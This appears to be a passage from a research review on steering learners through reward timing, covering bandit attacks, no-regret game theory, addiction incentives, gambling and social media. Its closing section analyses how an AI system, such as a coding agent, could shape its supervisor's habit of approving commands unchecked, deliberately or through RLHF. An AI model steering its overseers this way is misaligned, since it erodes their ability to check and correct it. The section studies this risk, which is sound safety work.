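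V(x) = P(target | x) + max E[V(x′)]

Here P(target | x) is the chance that the learner presses the target on this trial. E is the average over the learner's random choices, and the maximum is over the controller's four moves. When there are too many states to list, a controller can approximate V, as Dezfouli and colleagues did with deep Q-learning.

The controller's move affects only the second term, because the learner sees the outcome after pressing. A reward can therefore influence only later presses, so a reward on trial 100, the last trial, has no influence.

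For simple learners, a computer can solve the problem exactly by working backwards from trial 100. If the learner stores only which button to press next, its memory has two possible values. Each button can have between 0 and 25 rewards left, and there are 100 trials, which makes 2 × 26 × 26 × 100 = 135,200 combinations. A Q-learner stores two estimates. Rounding each to the nearest hundredth gives about 690 million combinations, which is still manageable.

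Engineers call a system controllable if some series of inputs can take it from any state to any other. Most learners in this task are only partly controllable. They learn only about the button they press, so the controller can't change their estimate of a button they avoid. The controller also eventually runs out of rewards. If a learner chooses partly at random, even setting its memory exactly would not fully control its choices.

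### Three learners under the equal-reward constraint

The three learners below play the standard two-button task.

A win-stay, lose-shift learner repeats a press that was rewarded and switches after one that wasn't. Suppose it starts on the target. The controller rewards the target on each of the first 25 trials, so the learner stays there. It assigns the other button's 25 rewards to the same trials, and the learner never receives them. No rewards remain from trial 26 on, so the learner alternates, starting with the target. That adds 38 target presses in the last 75 trials, for a total of 63.

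No other schedule can produce more than 63 target presses. At most 25 target presses can be rewarded, and after each unrewarded one the learner presses the other button on the next trial, unless the session has ended. A learner that presses the target n times must therefore press the other button at least n − 26 times. The presses on the two buttons add up to 100, so n can't exceed 63. A controller working against the target could reduce the target presses to 38, so the order of the rewards can change this learner's target presses by up to 25 in 100.

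A greedy averaging learner is much easier to keep on the target button. It always presses the button with the higher average payout per press so far, choosing at random if the two are equal. Both averages start at zero. The controller rewards only the target until the learner has received one reward there. After that, the target's average can shrink but never return to zero, so the learner never presses the other button again. On average, the learner presses the other button only once before its first reward, so the target share is about 99%.

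This learner is easy to capture but far from controllable. No schedule could move it to the other button at trial 50, because it would never press that button and find its rewards.

The greedy learner gets stuck on the target because it has a long memory. Even the crude schedule that puts the target's rewards first and the other button's last would keep it choosing the target on nearly 100% of trials. Dan and Loewenstein's simulated Q-learner, which gradually forgets old rewards, chose the target on only 55% of trials under that schedule.

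A Q-learner with the softmax rule forgets and also chooses partly at random. If the controller spreads the target's 25 rewards evenly over the session, a quarter of target presses pay, and the learner's estimate settles near 0.25. If the estimate for the other button stayed at zero, the chance of pressing the target would be

β = 3: 1 / (1 + e^(−3 × 0.25)) ≈ 68%

β = 5: 1 / (1 + e^(−5 × 0.25)) ≈ 78%

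These figures favour the controller because they ignore any rewards the learner finds on the other button. At a target share of 68%, the learner presses the other button 32 times. If that button's rewards were also spread evenly, about eight of those presses would earn a reward. The two estimates would then converge, and the target share would fall back toward 50%. To have any lasting influence, the controller must hide the other button's rewards, as in the earlier four-trial example. It can also save the target's rewards for trials when the learner is especially likely to press the target, so that fewer are wasted. The two percentages are therefore rough guides rather than strict limits.

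The learner's randomness limits the controller even when rewards are plentiful. If every target press earned a reward and no other press did, a Q-learner with β = 3 would still choose the target only about 95% of the time. A greedy learner that picked a button at random on one trial in ten would press the non-target button about five times in 100, even if the controller arranged the rewards perfectly. Each non-target press counts against the controller and could reveal a reward that the controller was trying to hide from the learner.

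The best controllers tested on people got them to choose the target about 70% of the time, well below the greedy learner's 99%. Forgetting and exploration could explain much of that gap, but the closeness of 70% to the 68% figure doesn't show that people are Q-learners with β = 3.

### What if the controller can alter the rewards?

An attacker that can change each reward after seeing the learner's choice is much more powerful. In *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, Jun, Ma and colleagues (2018) tested such an attacker, with no equal-reward constraint, on two standard algorithms. The first, ε-greedy, usually picks the option with the highest average reward so far but sometimes picks at random, less often as time passes. The second, UCB ("upper confidence bound"), adds a bonus to the average of any option it has rarely tried.

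The attacker leaves the target option's rewards alone. When the algorithm picks another option, the attacker lowers the reward just enough to keep that option's average below the target's by a safety margin. The attacker doesn't need to know the options' true average rewards, because it can use the rewards it has seen.

The attack is cheap because it makes itself rarely necessary. Once the target looks best, ε-greedy picks another option only when it explores. Suppose the chance of exploring on trial t is 1/t. Over T trials, the expected number of explorations is

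1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/T ≈ ln T + 0.58

That is about 10 explorations in 10,000 trials, and with two options, about half of them land on the non-target option. Making the session ten times longer adds only about 2.3 explorations, so the total the attacker has to subtract grows with the logarithm of time. If the attacker raised the target's rewards instead, it would have to do so on nearly every trial, and the total it added would grow in proportion to time.

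In one simulation, the target's average reward was 0.1 lower than the other option's. The attacked ε-greedy algorithm chose the target in 9,994 of 10,000 rounds, compared with 6 rounds without the attack. UCB chose it in 156 of ten million rounds without the attack and in all but two with it.

The attack doesn't carry over to the two-button task, where the controller can't change a reward after the press. Jun and colleagues also let the attacker reduce a reward by any amount, and left bounded or all-or-nothing rewards for later work.

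### Does a low-regret guarantee protect the learner?

Both of these algorithms normally have low regret, which one might expect to protect them. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, reviews what such guarantees do and don't prevent. Over n rounds, the average regret is

regret = (reward from the best single option − reward the learner earned) / n

A no-regret algorithm is one whose average regret approaches zero as the number of rounds grows, whatever the sequence of rewards. It may still have some regret after any given number of rounds.

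In the two-button task, a learner who presses only the target has zero regret, because the other button would have given the same 25 rewards. A learner who tosses a coin before every press also has zero regret on average. Low regret therefore doesn't indicate how strongly a controller has influenced a choice between equal options.

Even seeing the rewards on both buttons may not help a learner resist steering. Exponential weights is a standard no-regret algorithm that learns every option's reward after each round. It gives each option a weight, multiplies that weight by 1 + ε whenever the option gives a reward, and chooses options with probabilities proportional to their weights. Hartline gives a value of ε that balances fast learning against stability, about 0.083 for two options and 100 rounds.

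Suppose the controller uses the crude schedule, with the target's rewards in the first 25 trials and the other button's in the last 25. By trial 26, the target's weight is 1.083²⁵ ≈ 7.4 times the other's, so the algorithm chooses the target with a probability of 88% for the next 50 trials. Over the whole session, it chooses the target on about 80% of trials on average. It earns an average of 24.6 rewards, less than half a reward below the best single option.

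The crude schedule gives the target the largest possible lead before every trial, so no schedule could steer this algorithm further under the equal-reward constraint. The algorithm chooses the target four times in five, even though it is shown every reward and loses almost no reward.

A no-regret guarantee offers protection against a controller that wants to reduce the learner's earnings. Hartline proves that a learner that doesn't randomize can always be made to do badly, because an adversary can predict each choice and reward every other option. Exponential weights avoids this by choosing at random. But a controller that only wants to increase the target share doesn't need to reduce the learner's earnings.

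### Exploiting a learner that keeps running totals

Game theorists study cases where the two sides' interests are more complicated than in the two-button task. A planner, who acts as the controller, and a learner each choose an action in every round, and both actions affect what each side earns.

The usual benchmark is the Stackelberg value, the most a planner could earn by committing in advance to one strategy, to which the learner then picks its best response. The strategy may include fixed probabilities, such as playing each of two actions half the time. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, proved that, under mild conditions, a planner can get arbitrarily close to this value against any no-regret learner. They also showed that the planner can sometimes do much better by changing its strategy partway through.

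The learners at risk are mean-based ones, such as exponential weights, which rarely choose an action whose total payoff so far is well below the best. The game below is a version of Deng and colleagues' example. In each cell, the first number is the planner's payoff and the second is the learner's.

| Planner's action | Learner plays Left | Learner plays Middle | Learner plays Right |
|---|---|---|---|
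| Up | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Down | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The planner wants to play Down while the learner plays Right. If the planner committed to playing Down more than half the time, the learner would choose Middle and the planner would lose 2 each round. If it committed to playing Up at least half the time, it could avoid Middle but would average no more than zero. The Stackelberg value is therefore zero.

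Suppose the planner plays Up for 50 rounds and then Down for 50, against a learner that always picks the action with the highest total. During the first half, the learner plays Left and the planner earns nothing. After round 50, the totals for Left, Middle and Right are 5, −50 and 0. When the planner switches to Down, Left loses its lead after five rounds and the learner moves to Right. Middle is now the better response, but its total is still about −45, so the learner stays with Right for the last 45 rounds. The planner earns 90 over the 100 rounds instead of zero.

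The learner mistakenly judges Middle by its record from the first half, after conditions have changed. A stronger guarantee called no swap regret prevents this. For each action the learner chose, swap regret measures how much more another action would have earned in those same rounds. In the example, Middle would have earned 1 more than Right in every round when the learner chose Right, so the swap regret is at least 45. A no-swap-regret learner would have switched to Middle much sooner, and the plan would have failed.

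Deng and colleagues proved that, in the long run, no planner can average more than the Stackelberg value against a no-swap-regret learner. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) shows that for any learner without the no-swap-regret guarantee, there is some game in which a planner can beat that value by a lasting margin.

With only two actions, every no-regret learner also has no swap regret, so the cap applies automatically. In the two-button task, however, the cap is a target share of 100%, so it doesn't protect people. A planner could commit to rewarding each button at random a quarter of the time. The learner would then have no reason to prefer either button, and under the usual definition of the benchmark, it breaks such ties in the planner's favour by always choosing the target.

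Near-ties cause a similar problem. Hartline gives a game in which the planner earns 1 when the learner picks an option that is worse for the learner by ε. The game's Stackelberg value is zero, but if the learner's average regret is r, the planner may earn up to r/ε per round. With ε = 0.01, an average regret of 0.005 could let the planner earn 0.5 per round. The learner is therefore least protected against steering when its options have equal or nearly equal payoffs, as with two equal buttons.

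### Steering by payment

A planner could also pay learners to change their behaviour. *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2026) examines how much this must cost when the planner can pay players but can't fine them. Suppose two players are stuck on action A, but would both be better off if they both played action B. Neither gains by switching alone, so each needs an incentive to move.

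No fixed total budget guarantees success against every pair of no-regret players. The players could stay on A whenever the mediator's offers gave neither a reason to leave. If an offer made A unstable, they could respond in a way that cost the mediator more than half a unit. With a budget of 100 units, the mediator could afford fewer than 200 such offers. After that, the players could play A indefinitely while keeping their regret low.

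The mediator can succeed if its total payments keep growing, even if the average payment per round shrinks toward zero. In Zhang and colleagues' scheme, the mediator pays each player a small bonus for choosing B, plus 1 unit in compensation if the other player doesn't choose B. This makes B the better choice whatever the other player does. Once both choose B, the mediator no longer has to pay the compensation, and the bonus can be very small if the game is long.

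The payments shrink slowly. If payoffs range from 0 to 1 and each player's total regret over T rounds is at most √T, the theorem limits the average payment per round to about 0.57 over 10,000 rounds and about 0.057 over 100 million.

These payments change the incentives, so they aren't feedback-only influence. The impossibility result still has a close parallel in the two-button task, where the controller has no extra money to offer. Someone who chooses by coin toss has zero expected regret, and no reward schedule can move their average target share away from 50%. A controller that relies on timing alone can influence only learners whose choices depend on past rewards.

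### Can the controller find the best plan?

A very effective plan may exist but be impractical to find. In *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners*, Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman (2025) proved that, unless P = NP, no reasonably fast method can always find a plan close to the best against a learner using exponential weights, even when the planner knows both sides' payoffs and the exact learning rule. A plan is close if it falls short of the best plan by an amount per round that shrinks toward zero as the game gets longer. P = NP would mean that fast solutions exist for a large class of problems that most computer scientists believe have none.

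The proof turns a version of the travelling salesman problem, the search for the best route through a set of cities, into a game against the learner. A fast method for steering the learner would also find good routes quickly, which would imply P = NP.

*The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) extended the result to a broad class of mean-based learners and to planners that can randomize their actions. The proof uses the problem of finding a large set of points in a network, no two of which are directly linked. In the corresponding game, the planner must activate a point before earning from it. Activating linked points makes "alarm" actions attractive to the learner, which earn the planner nothing if chosen. A highly profitable plan therefore reveals a large set of points with no direct links between them.

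This difficulty does little to protect a learner in a task with two buttons, because the hard games have many actions, and the number grows with the length of the game. Assos and colleagues note that fast methods already exist for games with two actions per side and for learners with small memories. The worst-case results also don't rule out finding a good plan in a particular game, or a plan that is useful without being nearly optimal.

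Games in which one side's gain is the other's loss are easier too. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis show that a planner can choose the best response to the learner's current behaviour in each round. Its total falls short of the best possible plan by no more than the learner's regret bound. But the planner also has less to gain, because every extra point it wins adds to the learner's regret.

### Does noise protect the learner?

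Random choices limited the controller's influence on the Q-learner. Noise in the learner's information might also protect it, since the planner could no longer predict its choices exactly. *Noise Shapes the Surplus* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) studies this in games where one side's gain is the other's loss. In its example, a goalkeeper uses a penalty taker's record to learn which way to dive. The goalkeeper's information contains errors, and the penalty taker knows the goalkeeper's learning rule but can't see the errors.

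Noise alone doesn't remove the penalty taker's advantage. Under the paper's conditions, repeating one fixed strategy gains at most a constant amount above the fair value of the game, however long play continues. A penalty taker can do better by varying the strategy to exploit the goalkeeper's adjustments, for example by favoring the left to draw the goalkeeper that way, then favoring the right. If the goalkeeper uses a standard learning rate that falls over time, and the noise and the game meet further conditions, the total gain grows at least in proportion to √T.

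This advantage is small per round in a long game. If the total gain were exactly √T, it would be 100 points over 10,000 rounds, or 0.01 per round. The result also concerns the opponent's gain rather than target share. A learner can choose too randomly for a controller to hold it on one option, yet still react predictably enough for an opponent to profit.

### Where people differ from these learners

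Many of these results describe long-run behavior, but the button task lasts only 100 trials. For exponential weights, Hartline's more precise bound guarantees an average of only about 14.6 rewards over those trials, far fewer than choosing by coin toss would earn. Even if people were no-regret learners, we could infer little from the guarantee about a session this short.

People also forget, which can protect them from a patient planner. Playing Up and then Down works because the learner still counts Middle's losses from many rounds ago. Suppose the learner instead updates its estimates for all three actions with a learning rate of 0.1. After the planner switches to Down, the learner plays Right for only about six rounds instead of 45, because Middle overtakes Right within seven rounds. The planner would have to keep rebuilding the learner's false impression, and each attempt would bring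 a smaller gain.

The planner may also not know what the learner wants. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar, 2025) proves that if the learner's payoffs are unknown, no single method can reach the Stackelberg value against every no-regret learner, even when the planner has narrowed the payoffs down to two possibilities. In the button task, the controller knows that a reward is worth one cent, but not how much a person enjoys exploring or dislikes repeating the same action.

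A planner could try to learn these preferences by watching how the person responds, but this may take a long time. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) shows that, against some mean-based learners, the number of rounds needed to find the best fixed strategy can grow exponentially with the size of the game. To see how the learner responds to an action, the planner must repeat it long enough to outweigh the learner's earlier experience, so each new test takes longer than the last. No-swap-regret learners respond sooner, so a planner can learn about them much faster, although it can't exploit them beyond the benchmark.

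Most of the theory also assumes that the learner follows one rule throughout. A person might instead change how they choose because they suspect that someone is arranging the rewards, or because they stop caring about a few cents.

People may still resemble low-regret learners in some settings. Hartline describes work by Noam Nisan and Gali Noti, who inferred people's preferences from several experimental datasets by assuming low regret. Their method predicted better than classical economic models. Low regret is therefore a useful assumption about people, but this result doesn't show whether they are mean-based learners or have the stronger protection of no swap regret. Researchers could test this by having people play the Up-and-Down game for real money against a planner that switches halfway, and counting how many rounds the players take to move to Middle.

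## How strong and lasting is the influence outside the laboratory?

The button task takes a few minutes and pays a few cents. Addiction clinics, gambling machines and social media platforms reward people for weeks or years, often with much more at stake. These settings can show whether rewards still change behaviour when the choice matters, and what happens after the rewards stop. They give weaker evidence about the timing of rewards, because their size or something else usually changes too.

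### Paying people to stay off drugs

In contingency management, a clinic rewards patients each time a urine or breath test shows no drug use. *Contingency Management and Deliberative Decision-Making Processes* describes the two main ways of paying. In one, patients get vouchers. Each clean sample earns credit toward goods, and the credit per sample grows as clean samples accumulate. In one trial, the first clean sample was worth $2.50, and by the end of the first month a sample was worth $16.50.

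With prize draws, each clean sample earns a chance to win a prize. A typical draw has a 68% chance of a $1 prize and a 0.4% chance of a $100 prize, and fewer than 7% of draws win more than a dollar. The average draw is worth between $1 and $2.40. The draws work much like a gambling machine, except that the patient stakes no money.

Reviews usually report the difference between two groups in standard deviations, as Cohen's d. *Contingency management for treatment of substance use disorders* (2006) found an average d of 0.42 across 47 comparisons published between 1970 and 2002. *Prize-based contingency management for the treatment of substance abusers* (Benishek, Dugosh and colleagues, 2014) found an average of 0.46 at the end of treatment across 19 trials of prize draws. The trials differed in their patients, payments and comparison treatments, so the similar averages don't show that prizes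 work as well as vouchers.

The effect is larger for some drugs. *Contingency Management for Patients Receiving Medication for Opioid Use Disorder* reports a d of 0.70 for abstinence from stimulants such as cocaine among patients taking medication for opioid addiction. An effect of that size means that about 76% of the patients in contingency management did better than the average patient in the comparison group. With no effect, the figure would be 50%.

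Rewards can therefore change choices that are very important to people and very hard for them to change. But the clinic pays only for abstinence, which is like putting every reward on one button. To learn about schedules, we need trials that kept the total payment the same and changed how patients could earn it.

### Does the timing matter, or only the money?

Two trials paid the same amount of money earlier in treatment, and neither found a benefit. *Examining two different schedules of financial incentives for smoking cessation* (2014) reports a trial of 118 pregnant smokers in Vermont. One group received the usual vouchers for not smoking, another received a revised version that paid more at the start of the quit attempt, and a third received vouchers whether or not they smoked.

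| Vouchers | Not smoking early in pregnancy | Not smoking late in pregnancy |
|---|---|---|
| Usual schedule | 46% | 36% |
| More money early | 40% | 45% |
| Regardless of smoking | 13% | 18% |

Making the vouchers depend on abstinence had a large effect, but the two schedules did not differ significantly. With about 40 women in each group, the trial could easily have missed a difference of ten percentage points. *Prize contingency management for smoking cessation* (2014) reports that offering larger prizes in the first week, with the same total overall, also made no meaningful difference among 81 smokers in three groups.

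In *An experimental comparison of three different schedules of reinforcement of drug abstinence* (1996), 60 smokers tried to abstain for a week. Those whose payments rose with each clean test were less likely to start smoking again than those on fixed payments.

Roll and Higgins (2000), in *A within-subject comparison of three different schedules of reinforcement of drug abstinence*, tested why. Eighteen smokers each spent five days on a fixed payment, five on a rising payment, and five on a rising payment that went back to its starting value after a lapse. The total money available was the same on all three. The rising payment with a reset was better at keeping people abstinent than the other two, so the reset seems to matter more than the rise. Roll and Shoptaw, in *Contingency management*, also got the best results from a reset in a small pilot with people dependent on methamphetamine.

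The reset works partly by changing how much money a person loses by lapsing. In *The effects of fixed versus escalating reinforcement schedules on smoking abstinence* (2015), a 12-week trial with 146 smokers, the fixed group received $19.75 for every test they passed. The escalating group received $5 for the first test they passed and 50 cents more for each consecutive one. Someone who passed 60 tests in a row would earn $1,185 on either schedule.

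Suppose the person passes 40 tests and fails the 41st. On the fixed schedule, the failure costs $19.75. If the rising schedule resets the payment to $5 after a failure, the person loses $25 on that test and $20.50 on each of the remaining 19, about $415 in all.

The rising payments maintained abstinence for longer in that trial. But a patient who knows the terms has a strong financial reason not to lapse, so the payments are an incentive as well as a schedule. RaCaS similarly restarted its pattern after a person tried the other button, but its participants had to discover this for themselves, and each reward was worth only a cent.

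### What remains after the payments stop?

Most of the effect seems to disappear within six months. Benishek and colleagues found that the average effect size (d) for prize draws fell from 0.46 at the end of treatment to 0.33 over the next three months. At six months it was −0.09 (95% CI −0.28 to 0.10), though only six trials had followed patients that long. *Follow-up treatment effects of contingency management and motivational interviewing on substance use* (2017) also found a significant effect of contingency management at three months but not later.

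The six-month result gives no sign that prize draws have a lasting effect, although animals usually persist longer after occasional rewards than after constant ones.

Ginley, Pfund and colleagues (2021) reached a more optimistic conclusion in *Long-Term Efficacy of Contingency Management Treatment Based on Objective Indicators of Abstinence*. They combined 23 trials that used urine tests to measure drug use up to a year after the incentives ended. Patients who had received contingency management had 1.22 times the odds of abstinence of comparison patients, with a confidence interval from 1.01 to 1.44. If 30% of the comparison patients were abstinent, about 34% of the contingency management patients would be.

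The two reviews' results are closer than their conclusions. An odds ratio of 1.22 corresponds to a d of about 0.11, which is just above the top of the six-month interval for prize draws. Both results are compatible with a small lasting benefit. Many of the comparison patients in Ginley and colleagues' trials received other established treatments, so the benefit over no treatment could be larger.

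Paying patients for longer may help the effect last. Ginley and colleagues found better long-term results after longer treatment, although they tested 18 possible influences and could expect about one to appear significant by chance. Carpenedo, Kirby and colleagues, in *Extended voucher-based reinforcement therapy for long-term drug abstinence*, randomly assigned 130 patients to 12 or 36 weeks of vouchers for cocaine-free samples. During the first year, the 36-week group reported an average of 74 days of continuous abstinence, compared with 46 for the 12-week group. The difference didn't last into the second year, and the first-year figure includes many weeks when only the 36-week group was still receiving vouchers.

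*Impact of Continuing Care on Recovery From Substance Use Disorder* describes one exception, a trial in which 12 weeks of incentives for cocaine abstinence had a significant benefit over an 18-month follow-up. Even then, the rewards may not have created a lasting preference for abstinence. Someone who stays off cocaine for 12 weeks may get through withdrawal, repair relationships or find work, and these changes make it easier to continue. Nothing comparable would keep a person pressing the left button after its rewards stopped.

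### Do near misses keep gamblers playing?

A slot machine uses a random-ratio schedule, in which every spin has the same chance of winning regardless of earlier results. Players lose money on average, so their winnings alone cannot explain why they keep playing. The schedule might explain it, but so might hope of a jackpot or enjoyment of the game. Researchers have therefore tried changing one feature of a machine at a time.

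The best-known feature is the near miss, such as when a slot machine shows two matching symbols with a third just out of line. A near miss pays nothing, so an experimenter can change how often near misses appear without changing the wins. Varying near misses therefore separates the feedback from the size of the reward better than most clinic trials do, though a near miss is a way of displaying a loss.

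*Investigating Outcome Types and Betting Strategies in Roulette* describes earlier evidence that people gamble longer when near misses occur on about 30% of spins than when they occur on 15% or 45%. The proposed explanation is that near misses become rewarding because players associate them with wins. At 15%, they don't predict wins consistently enough, and at 45%, too few of them are paired with a win. *Autonomic responses during Gambling* lists other studies in which near misses felt unpleasant but increased players' motivation to continue.

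Experiments in *The Near-Miss Effect in Slot Machines* failed to reproduce the near-miss effect on persistence. The paper also cites eight earlier studies that had found no reliable effect but received less attention. Some of the disagreement is about how to read the same evidence. *Autonomic responses during Gambling* cites work by MacLin and colleagues in support of the effect, while *The Near-Miss Effect in Slot Machines* lists it among the failures to find the effect.

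Much of the evidence that near misses prolong play comes from a test in which people play for a while, the wins stop, and researchers measure how long they continue. One of the new experiments suggested that this test does not reliably detect whether something is rewarding, which weakens both the original findings and any failed replication that used it. Because studies that measured choices found no reliable effect either, near misses probably prolong play less than their reputation suggests. They could still influence which machine a person picks or how much they bet.

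Some machines also present losses as wins. If a player bets 5 cents on each of 20 lines and wins 40 cents on one, the machine plays its winning sounds even though the player has lost 60 cents. A player who counts this as a win will overestimate how often they win. But the sounds misrepresent the result, so this is closer to deception than to feedback-only influence.

An early run of wins would be a purer case of influence through order alone, because the wins are real and only their position changes. The experiments on first impressions by Vanlooy, Harris and colleagues come close to testing this, but each offered only gains or only losses. Gamblers face both, so neither experiment establishes how an early win affects them.

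### Do likes work as rewards?

People often compare social media to a Skinner box, the cage in which a rat presses a lever for food. *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement* (Lindström, Bellander and colleagues, 2021) tested the comparison on more than a million posts by 4,168 people on Instagram and three discussion forums. It examined whether recent likes predicted how long each person waited before posting again.

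In their model, posting again quickly takes effort, but waiting means missing out on likes. If τ is the wait, C the cost of effort and R the average rate of likes, a simple version of the total cost is

cost = C/τ + R × τ

The cost is lowest when the wait, τ, equals √(C/R). Doubling the rate of likes, R, should therefore shorten the wait by about 29%, and a 1% increase should shorten it by about 0.5%.

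The relationship was in the predicted direction but somewhat weaker than predicted. On Instagram, each 1% increase in the estimated reward rate was associated with a wait about 0.34% shorter. People's waits were about 18% (roughly eight hours) shorter when their reward rate was high than when it was low. On the three forums, the reductions were 8%, 16% and 18%. The learning model described about 70% of the Instagram users better than a model in which likes had no effect.

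These records can't show that likes caused the posting. An interesting holiday may lead someone both to post more often and to take better photographs, which receive more likes. So Lindström and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 176 people posted memes for 25 minutes and received likes that seemed to come from other participants. Each post received 0 to 9 likes in one half of the session and 10 to 19 in the other. People waited 10.9% longer between posts in the half with fewer likes.

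The experiment supports a causal effect, but a modest one. The average number of likes more than tripled, from 4.5 to 14.5 per post, for which the simple formula would predict a wait about 44% shorter. The experiment varied the number of likes rather than the timing of a fixed number, so it provides little evidence about schedules.

Later work suggests that habit is an important part of posting. *A computational model of reward learning and habits on social media* (Turner, Gunschera and colleagues, 2026) compared seven models on the posts of 2,696 Twitter users. The best models combined reward learning with a tendency to keep posting at the usual pace, and fitted the data better than Lindström and colleagues' model. Users tended to post again sooner after a post received more likes than expected. The most frequent posters showed more signs of habit.

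A platform might therefore find it harder to change a heavy user's posting by adjusting likes from day to day, and the same habit could keep that person posting after likes declined. People also differ by age. In Turner and colleagues' data, younger users relied more on reward learning, and *Youths’ sensitivity to social media feedback* found that adolescents had a higher learning rate than adults in a model of their Instagram posts.

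### What happened when researchers gave people upvotes?

*Good Question!* (Wachs, Röseler and colleagues, 2026) tested upvotes as a reward on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions. In 2022 the researchers gave anonymous upvotes to randomly chosen new questions. The analysis covered 22,856 people, who didn't know they were in an experiment. Some received one upvote, some two and most none.

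Over the next four weeks, 28.8% of people who received an upvote asked another question, compared with 27.1% of the others. The effect on answering was larger: 18.4% answered someone else's question, compared with 16.3% of the others. A second upvote had no detectable additional effect, though the experiment had little power to detect a small one.

After 12 weeks, the increase in asking had fallen to 1.1% and was no longer significant. The increase in answering had fallen from 12.9% to 6.4% but was still significant. A single upvote therefore had a small effect that lasted much longer than a button-task session.

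A simple account of reward does not easily explain the effect on answering, because the upvote rewarded a question. But the upvote also made the question more visible, which raised the chance that somebody answered it. Wachs and colleagues estimate that this could account for up to about 65% of the effect on answering, but at most about 20% of the effect on asking. Someone who received help may have felt more willing to help others, or may have returned to the site more often.

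About a third of the intended sample was also missing, mainly because people had deleted their questions, and the loss was greater in the group without upvotes. In the worst case, this loss could explain the overall increase in either asking or answering, but not the increases among people who received exactly one upvote.

The experiment varied whether people received a reward, but not when they received it. It also measured how much people participated, whereas a controller in the button task tries to change which option they choose. Wachs and colleagues cite research closer to that goal, which found that people who received Gold awards from other users on the discussion site Reddit posted more, and that their later posts resembled the ones that had earned the awards. Those awards were public and cost the giver money, so they may have had more influence than an ordinary upvote.

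No published field experiment appears to have changed the timing of likes while keeping their number the same. *Prosocial Design in Trust and Safety* (2025) describes a study of notifications in which people who received them in batches reported better moods and less stress than people who received them unpredictably. It also cites a Facebook study suggesting that fewer, better notifications can increase use over time. One would not expect this if unpredictable alerts were the main reason people return, but the study changed the quality of the alerts as well as their number.

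A platform can also change what people see. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports an experiment in which a video platform changed the ranking of at most one of the roughly 400 videos the average user receives each day. Total use rose by about 2% during the campaign week and night-time use by nearly 15%, and some of the increase in engagement lasted several weeks. The position of a single item can evidently affect use, but the users also saw different content, so the result can't be attributed to reward timing.

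### How much do effects shrink outside the laboratory?

Research on nudges suggests that published effects may be overstated. Mertens and colleagues concluded from a meta-analysis of more than 200 studies that nudges were effective in many settings and that publication bias, the tendency for journals to publish positive results more often, was moderate. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalysed the data, corrected for this bias, and found no evidence of an average effect.

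An average near zero can combine some nudges that work with many that don't. In *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, a separate response to the same meta-analysis, Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022) also rejected its optimistic reading, but emphasized the conditions under which nudges work.

The best evidence that nudges have some effect comes from a full record of trials, rather than only those published in journals. *Exploring open science practices in behavioural public policy research* describes a comparison by Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos, who obtained the full record of 126 trials by two government-linked "nudge units", covering 23 million people. Nudges in these trials raised the share of people who took the desired action by an average of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in trials published in academic journals. The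 smaller effect was still statistically reliable.

There is little reason to apply the same proportion to reward schedules, which would reduce the 20-point shift under RaCaS to about 3 points. DellaVigna and Linos attributed most of the difference to selective publication and small academic studies. The result in the button task is probably real, since both versions of RaCaS and the controller trained by Dezfouli and colleagues produced nearly the same shift. It is less clear how much of that shift depends on the task.

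The laboratory task favours the controller, because a person must press one of the buttons and can judge them only by their rewards. Outside the laboratory, cravings, friends and years of experience with cigarettes also influence a smoker, and a social media user can post something else, ask for a friend's opinion or close the app. The order of rewards can therefore affect their choices less than in the laboratory, although longer exposure gives a controller more chances to use it.

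A platform could test this without changing how many likes each person receives. It could recruit people who post both photographs and text, and show one group their likes for photographs immediately but their likes for text the next day. A second group would get the reverse. The platform would have to hide the early counts from other users so that the delay didn't affect how many likes a post attracted. If the first group posted a larger share of photographs than the second, the timing would be responsible. The platform could end the delays after a month and record posts for several more months to see how long the preference lasted.

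## Could an AI system steer its human supervisors this way?

A person who supervises an AI system also learns from feedback. For example, when a coding agent asks permission to run a command, the programmer can approve it at once, reject it, or check it first. If approving at once saves a minute and nothing goes wrong, the programmer has a reason to do the same next time, whereas finding a dangerous command is a reason to check again. The system's behaviour produces much of this feedback, because it determines when successes and faults occur. The system is therefore in much the same position as the controller in the button task, with unchecked approval as the target option.

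No experiment found so far shows an AI system steering a supervisor through feedback alone. Robotics is a likely place to find one, since some researchers design robots that take a human partner's trust into account when planning. Among the experiments described so far, the closest result comes from the trust game, in which Dezfouli and colleagues' controller repaid investors generously and then cut the repayments, but those investors were its trading partners, not its supervisors. There is more evidence on the narrower question of whether the pattern of a system's successes and failures changes how much people rely on it.

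### Steering on purpose and by accident

To steer its supervisor deliberately, an AI system would have to predict how the supervisor learns, then choose its own behaviour to change the supervisor's later decisions. The button-task controllers did this with presses.

Steering could also happen by accident, without such a plan. Developers often train AI systems by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare outputs and training makes the preferred kind more common. Suppose several versions of a system make the same number of mistakes, but the one that makes them late in a session gets the most approvals. Training on approval could favour that version even though nobody wanted late mistakes.

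The strength of this pressure depends on how training assigns credit. If each answer earns credit only for its own approval, a system gains nothing by affecting how people judge the next one. If training scores the whole session, an early answer also earns credit for the later approvals it makes more likely. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) write in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* that most RLHF for language models concerns single-step decisions. The risk should grow as developers train agents on longer tasks. Developers could also create this pressure without scoring whole sessions in training, by releasing whichever version users approve of most over several weeks.

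### Does the order of successes and failures change reliance?

In principle, order shouldn't affect a supervisor's final opinion of a system whose reliability is constant. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, compare people with a standard rule for such a learner:

belief = (S × p + c) / (S + c + f)

Here p is the person's initial estimate of how often the system is right, S is how many observations that estimate counts as, and c and f are the numbers of successes and failures since then. With p = 70% and S = 10, six successes and four failures give an estimate of 65% in any order. But the estimate rises to 81% partway through if the successes come first, and falls to 50% if the failures come first. Even an ideal learner therefore relies on the system more at some moments than at others.

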